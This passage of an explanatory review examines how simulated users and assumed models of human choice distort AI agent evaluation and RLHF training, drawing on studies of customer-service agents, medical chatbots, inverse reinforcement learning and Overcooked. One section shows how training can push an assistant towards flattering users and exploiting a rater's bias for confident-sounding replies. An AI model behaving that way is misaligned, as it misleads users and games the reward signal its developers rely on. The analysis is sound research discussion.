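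Stopping early even improved some scores, because the unspoiled simulator took more turns than real users, and cutting it short brought its conversations closer to theirs in length. The researchers compared six simulators, and none was best at all three things they measured: ranking agents, matching people's overall behaviour and staying faithful to the individual user.

### Medical advice from chatbots

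Wrong assumptions about how users behave matter more when the users are ill. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. The study appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in 2026.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 responses. Because the assignment was random, a difference between the groups is good evidence about the effect of the chatbot.

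The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. In another test, a language model played the patient in 300 conversations with the same chatbots.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

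People without a chatbot chose the right response about as often as people with one, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. Given the figures in the table, those odds imply that people without a chatbot named one at most about 48% of the time, while the simulated patients did so 60.7% of the time. A company that compared its simulated patients with people using search engines would therefore have concluded that the chatbots helped people name conditions, when people did worse with them.

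The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations with people, compared with 94.9% when they had the full scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Even when a model suggested a relevant condition, people often left it out of their answers. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

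The simulated patients' scores also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. For each chatbot, Bean and colleagues fitted a line predicting people's score on a scenario from the simulated patients' score. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so a higher simulated score didn't predict a higher human one. For choosing a response, the slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20. Even with the steepest slope, 0.33, a simulated score 30 points higher predicts a human score only about 10 points higher.

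Those last slopes are hard to interpret because, for 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right response either every time or never. If people's scores ran only from 30% to 60%, even a simulator that ranked the scenarios well would have a slope of about 0.3. The margins of error were also wide, at 0.25 or more. The results for naming conditions are therefore stronger evidence against these simulated patients.

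Bean and colleagues collected the human data in autumn 2024, and newer chatbots may be better at asking for missing symptoms. The participants were also imagining an illness instead of feeling one. These limitations don't explain why the simulated patients' results differed from the human participants' results, because both groups used the same chatbots and scenarios.

### What simulators are good for

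Simulators are far cheaper than people. The 909 human conversations in *SimulatorArena* cost about $10,000, or $11 each, and the paper puts simulation at less than 3% of the cost of human evaluation. A company can run thousands of simulated conversations overnight whenever it changes its agent.

Simulated users can repeat a task without remembering it. Yao and colleagues used this to measure reliability. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks on average, but the chance that it would succeed on the same task eight times in a row was below 25%. Eight different people would also have no memory of earlier attempts, but the results would mix the agent's inconsistency with the differences between customers.

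Developers often need only a ranking. If a simulator raises every agent's success rate by 10 points, the best agent still comes first. *SimulatorArena* gives some of the best evidence for using simulators to rank assistants, because people had rated nine of them. When the simulator got a profile of the user's knowledge, preferences and writing style, the correlation between its ratings and people's rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing documents. But the researchers extracted those profiles from the same real conversations, and a company testing a new product wouldn't have such conversations yet.

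Bodhwani and colleagues ranked 25 versions of customer-service agents by having a language model judge their conversations with simulated customers. The ranking correlated at 0.94 with the agents' success on the tasks, and at 0.93 when a different model played the customer. But when two agents had nearly equal success rates, the judge picked the worse one 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% when the rates were far apart. The conversations included no real customers, so the study shows only that the judge usually identifies which agent serves simulated customers better.

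A ranking of agents can be wrong if the simulator helps some agents more than others. Suppose one agent always asks for missing details and succeeds 70% of the time. Another succeeds 80% of the time when the customer gives the order number at the start, and 60% of the time otherwise. If 90% of simulated customers give the number at the start but only 30% of real customers do, the second agent scores 78% in simulation and 66% with people, so it ranks first in simulation but second with people. The two τ-bench studies can't show how often this happens, because people talked to only one agent in each study.

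Simulated users can also match real users on an overall outcome but differ in the details. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then had a digital twin of each person repeat the tasks. The twins matched people's decisions on whether to buy with an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product. The 0.9 may also overstate how well the twins predicted those decisions, because if 82% of the shopping trips had ended in a purchase, a twin that always bought something would have scored the same. A shop could perhaps use such twins to predict whether customers would complete a purchase, but not what they would buy.

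Some tests don't require simulated users to be typical. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) tests agents with customers who have legitimate goals but are deliberately difficult. If an agent refunds the wrong person because a customer is confusing, the fault is worth fixing even if few customers are like that. The test can't show how often the fault would occur in practice.

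Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and includes easy and hard ones. The set needs to be larger when the agents perform more similarly. If two agents each succeed about 60% of the time and the conversations are independent, about 80 human conversations per agent give a margin of error of 15 percentage points on the difference. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 740 conversations per agent, which would cost over $8,000 per agent at *SimulatorArena*'s prices.

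## Training on assumed or simulated human behaviour

Testing an assistant with unrealistic simulated customers produces a misleading score, while training it with them changes how the assistant behaves. Assumptions about people also enter training through the formulas that turn human choices into a training signal.

### From choices to rewards

Developers often show people two replies to the same request and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model, which gives every reply a score (its reward), so that the scores explain people's choices as well as possible. Finally, they train the assistant to write replies that score highly. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), needs a preference model to get from choices to scores. The usual one puts the probability that a person picks reply A over reply B at

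$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{e^{\beta r_A}}{e^{\beta r_A}+e^{\beta r_B}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are how good the replies are for that person, and $\beta$ is how reliably people choose the better one. When $\beta$ is zero they pick at random, and when it is very large they nearly always pick the better reply.

Suppose people pick A 60% of the time. A developer who assumes $\beta=1$ would infer a gap in quality of $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$. If the true $\beta$ is 0.5, the gap is 0.81. The choices are the same in both cases, so the developer can't tell from them which gap is right.

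Assuming $\beta=1$ when it is really 0.5 is fairly harmless, because it halves every estimated gap in value between replies and leaves their ranking unchanged. Assuming the same $\beta$ for everything does more damage when people judge some qualities more reliably than others. Suppose accuracy is worth 1 point to users and a warm tone 0.5. Accuracy is hard to check ($\beta=0.5$), so users pick the more accurate of two otherwise equal replies only 62% of the time. Tone is easy to judge ($\beta=2$), so they pick the warmer one 73% of the time. A developer who assumes $\beta=1$ for both will conclude that accuracy is worth 0.5 and warmth 1, and will train an assistant that sacrifices accuracy for warmth.

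### How much a wrong model of people matters

Most of the theory is about a related method, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goal from their actions. It also needs an assumption about how people act on their goals, usually that they tend to choose the best action but sometimes make mistakes.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves a discouraging result and a reassuring one. The discouraging result covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any recorded behaviour, there is a possible person who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed one but whose real goal is very far from the inferred one. The researchers constructed this person by changing the assumed behaviour only at the recorded actions, and real people are unlikely to differ from the assumed person in only those places.

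The reassuring result is that, under an extra condition, the expected squared error in the inferred goal is at most

$$\frac{2}{c}\,D,$$

where $D$ is the average difference between assumed and real behaviour, and $c$ is a constant that depends on the task. Halving the error in the model of people then halves the limit on the error in the goal. The condition is roughly that making an option better never makes people less likely to choose it over another. This sounds safe, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that breaks it.

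They also tested the method on the behaviour of ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then inferred the pad's position from the imitator's behaviour. The estimate improved as their model of the pilot more closely matched the imitator, and small errors in the model never caused large errors in the estimate. This was an easy test, though, because the only unknown was a single number.

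Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examined which errors in a model of human behaviour are tolerable when the inferred goal must rank every possible course of action correctly. For the usual model, the only tolerable error is a wrong value of $\beta$, which sets how reliably people choose better actions. If only the best course of action has to be identified correctly, it's enough that people choose the best action more often than any other in each situation. If the model assumes that people always act optimally, no error is tolerable.

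If researchers were wrong about how much people discount the future, none of the standard models of human behaviour could guarantee identifying even the best course of action. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a small error in the discount rate would have a small effect. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that this isn't guaranteed. They measured the distance between two goals on a scale from 0, where the goals rank everything alike, to 1, where they rank everything in opposite order. Any error in the discount rate, however small, can leave the inferred goal at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one.

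An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose each step of delay reduces a reward to 99% of its value, and a goal includes a bonus of 990 for entering a corridor and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. These cancel exactly, since $990-0.99\times 1{,}000=0$, so a person with this goal would behave as if neither existed. At 98%, the same crossing would give a net gain of 10. If the bonus and penalty were a thousand times larger, the gain would be 10,000, which could outweigh everything else in the goal. So a goal that fits someone's behaviour perfectly at one discount rate can be absurd at a slightly different one.

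Hong and colleagues' reassuring result is compatible with this, because they assume the data identify a single goal. Skalse and Abate want a guarantee for every conceivable goal, including ones with enormous rewards that cancel out. They also object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, because a reward of 0.01 for helping someone is numerically close to −0.01, but the two lead to opposite behaviour.

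In practice, better models of people probably do help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of people caused large errors in the inferred goal, and less wrong models caused smaller ones. It also describes work by Freedman and colleagues on mistakes about which options a person had. These mistakes can be catastrophic. For example, if a user picks the first draft because she never scrolled down to the second, her click isn't evidence about which draft is better.

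### What people base their choices on

When people compare two stretches of behaviour, such as clips of a car being driven, the developer also has to decide what the rewards in the formula refer to. The usual assumption is that people add up the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far the driver departed from the best possible choices, which they call regret. If chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

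$$V_{\text{start}}-\left(\text{rewards in the clip}+V_{\text{end}}\right),$$

where $V$ is the most reward that the driver could still collect from a given position. A clip with perfect driving has a regret of zero.

In one example from Knox and colleagues, a car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In a second clip, a car scrapes the wall but escapes. The first clip has the higher total reward, because only the second includes a penalty for touching the wall, but the second has less regret. They suspected that most readers would prefer the second clip, and they tested the general idea with people.

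Researchers taught crowd workers a game about a delivery van, in which reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move usually lost one or two. After excluding people who seemed not to understand the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. On comparisons held back for testing, the formula based on regret had an average prediction error of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the one based on the sum of rewards and 0.69 for guessing. The three methods gave people's actual answers probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively.

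The regret formula therefore described people better, but neither formula predicted individual answers well. Some of the error was unavoidable because people could also answer "same", which these formulas can't predict.

The difference mattered more when the researchers learned rewards from the answers. With roughly 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret formula led to near-optimal driving more often than the sum-of-rewards formula. With about 180 or more, both always did. But Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons only to help the sum-of-rewards formula. Without that batch, it led to worse driving than moving at random.

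One reason is that comparing totals can't show whether each step should lose points. If two three-step clips have totals of −3 and −2, adding 2 points to every step changes the totals to 3 and 4. The difference is still 1, so the formula predicts the same choices. But a van that loses a point per step should hurry to its destination, while one that gains a point per step should drive around for ever.

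Much of this matters less for chatbots than for AI agents that work through long tasks, because chatbot raters usually compare single replies. A rater could judge an agent's half-finished work by what it has achieved so far or by whether its approach is sensible.

### Getting people to fit the formula

Developers could also try to get people to answer as the formula assumes, rather than changing the formula to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They showed people each clip's total reward or regret, taught them to calculate it, or reworded the question. The ordinary question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to think about regret, they asked which path "reflects better decision-making". To encourage them to think about total reward, they asked which had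 "better immediate outcomes".

| Change | Formula they aimed for | People per group | Did answers fit it better? | Did the learned rewards improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on screen | Sum | about 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Figures on screen | Regret | about 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Sum | 10 | Yes | No, they got worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Sum | 10 | Yes | Yes |
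| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Sum | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 | Not clearly | Yes |

Displaying the figures worked best, but developers can't do this in practice because they would need to know the rewards they are trying to learn. Training worked when people stayed with the same game, but in a new game, people who had learned to calculate regret didn't follow it any more closely than untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues blame fatigue, and point out that the untrained group's answers already fitted regret fairly well.

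When people learned to add up rewards, their answers fitted the formula better, but the rewards inferred from those answers got worse. The researchers attribute this to the formula's limited ability to identify the right rewards. So if a formula is a poor guide to what people want, teaching people to follow it may only hide the problem.

The wording of questions also had unintended effects. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people weigh how well each path turned out, but the question significantly shifted answers towards regret.

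These results need repeating with more people. Each person in the smaller groups compared about 50 pairs of clips, and the statistical tests appear to treat these answers as independent, which makes the evidence from ten people look stronger than it is. Still, the experiments suggest that feedback depends on the question, much as survey answers do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite evidence that people change their ratings when they think they are training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm.

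### Training with simulated partners, raters and users

Some of the clearest experiments on simulated people use a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and serve soup together. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll and colleagues (2019) trained some AI players with copies of themselves and others with a model that imitated human play. The players trained with copies did very well with each other but, when paired with the human model, did significantly worse than the players trained with it.

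Training with a human model also helped when the AI played with real people, but by less than in the simulated test, which had exaggerated the benefit. A related experiment used an AI player that planned its moves ahead. Having a human model helped this player only when its partner was that exact model, and a developer never has an exact model of a real customer.

Another approach is to train with many different simulated players, so that no single one has to be realistic. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes a method called fictitious co-play, which collects AI players from different training runs and stages of training. This gives partners with a range of skill levels, though they may not differ in how they prefer to play.

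*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example in which onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup, so all the simulated partners learn to make onion soup. When a person who dislikes onions starts on tomato soup, the AI player ruins it. Adding more simulated partners who wanted onion soup wouldn't have helped.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (November 2026) varied both the simulated partners and the kitchen layout during training. Seventy-three people then played a short game with each of six kinds of AI player, in random order, and the researchers report better coordination with their method than with earlier ones. This suggests that simulated partners can prepare an AI player for real people, at least in a game with few possible moves.

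Language models can also replace the people who compare replies. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) compares the choices of such simulated raters with the majority choice of three people, and reports high agreement at low cost. It also uses models trained on human comparisons to test whether simulated and real feedback rank six training methods the same way. This test suits researchers who only want to know which method is best. A company that trains a product on simulated ratings needs more than the right ranking, because its assistant will learn whatever the raters reward.

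*AlpacaFarm* also selected the human raters it used as its standard. It started with 34 and kept the 16 who agreed with the developers' own judgements more than 70% of the time. High agreement with these raters is weaker evidence of agreement with users who would have failed that check.

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant with simulated users. Ordinary RLHF often rewards only the next reply, which gives an assistant little reason to ask a question that will only help later in the conversation. Wu and colleagues instead simulated how the conversation might continue after each reply, and rewarded replies that led to better conversations.

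When language models judged the results, task performance was 18.5% higher than for the comparison assistants, and interactivity was 46.3% higher. Those figures could partly reflect patterns that simulated users and AI judges share. A study with 201 people provides better evidence, with satisfaction rising by 17.6% and the time people spent falling by 10.4%. So training with imperfect simulated users can produce an assistant that real people prefer, but these results don't show that the simulated users were realistic.

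### Why training makes small errors worse

A test measures how a model already behaves, so a scoring error that affects few of the model's replies has little effect on the overall score. But training on a reward model shifts the behaviour towards whatever the reward model overrates.

A common form of RLHF rewards high scores but penalises the assistant for drifting from its original behaviour. Suppose that 0.1% of an assistant's replies flatter the user, and that the reward model wrongly scores those replies higher than all the others, which it scores equally. Let $k$ be the size of this advantage divided by the strength of the penalty. If training finds the best compromise between score and penalty, the share of flattering replies becomes

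$$\frac{0.001\,e^{k}}{0.001\,e^{k}+0.999}.$$

| $k$ | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 10 | 96% |

When tested on the original assistant's replies, the reward model would be wrong about one in a thousand, but after strong training, nearly every reply could be of the kind it gets wrong.

A simulated rater's rate of agreement with people is weak evidence of how safe it is to train on, because the rate doesn't distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Suppose two raters each disagree with people on 10% of comparisons. One makes random slips, which mostly average out over thousands of comparisons. The other always prefers the reply that sounds more confident, and the assistant can exploit that preference every time.

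Training with simulated users causes a similar problem. If the simulated customers always volunteer their order numbers, the agent is never rewarded for asking for a missing one, and it may stop asking. Zhou and colleagues warn that such training could optimise agents in the wrong direction.

Training may also make an earlier check of the simulated users out of date. They may have matched people well in conversations with the original agent, but the trained agent behaves differently, and nobody has compared how people and simulated users react to its new behaviour. Developers therefore need to test the trained agent with people, as Wu and colleagues did, and may need to collect new human comparisons during training.

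### Whether a model should imitate people

Even a perfect record of how people behave wouldn't settle whether a model should copy them. Skalse and Abate distinguish two uses of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from behaviour. One is to find out what somebody wants, and then it matters a great deal whether the inferred goal is the real one. The other is to reproduce somebody's behaviour, and then any goal that leads to the same behaviour will do.

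In the Lunar Lander experiment, an AI pilot that imitated the human players would have crashed like them, while one that worked out where they were trying to land could have got there safely. Hong and colleagues add that an inferred goal can still be useful in a new situation where nobody has recorded human behaviour. But inferring goals requires a correct account of people's mistakes. A researcher who assumed that the players were expert pilots might conclude that they wanted to land short of the pad.

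A simulated respondent or customer should make the mistakes people make, because it stands in for them. A maths tutor shouldn't accept an invalid argument just because the conclusion is believable, even though people often do. Some human habits are worth copying because they are useful. Webson and colleagues consider it "more a feature than a bug" that models, like people, can do a task despite an irrelevant instruction. They reached that view only after testing people, but the habit would be useful in an assistant even if people lacked it.

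For questions of taste, such as which of two poems is more moving, there may be no standard apart from what people think. Developers still have to decide which people to ask and what to do when those people disagree, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that learning rewards from behaviour doesn't resolve either issue.

The hardest cases are those where a person's behaviour could be either a mistake or a preference. The Lunar Lander players crashed by mistake, while the Overcooked player made the slower soup because he didn't like onions. An AI partner should help the pilots land but let the cook make tomato soup. It often can't tell mistakes from preferences by observing behaviour alone. In 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that looking for the simplest joint explanation of people's goals and mistakes doesn't reliably find the right one. A cook who keeps choosing tomatoes might dislike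 onions, or might not have noticed that onion soup is quicker, and the easiest way to find out is to tell him it's quicker and see whether he switches.
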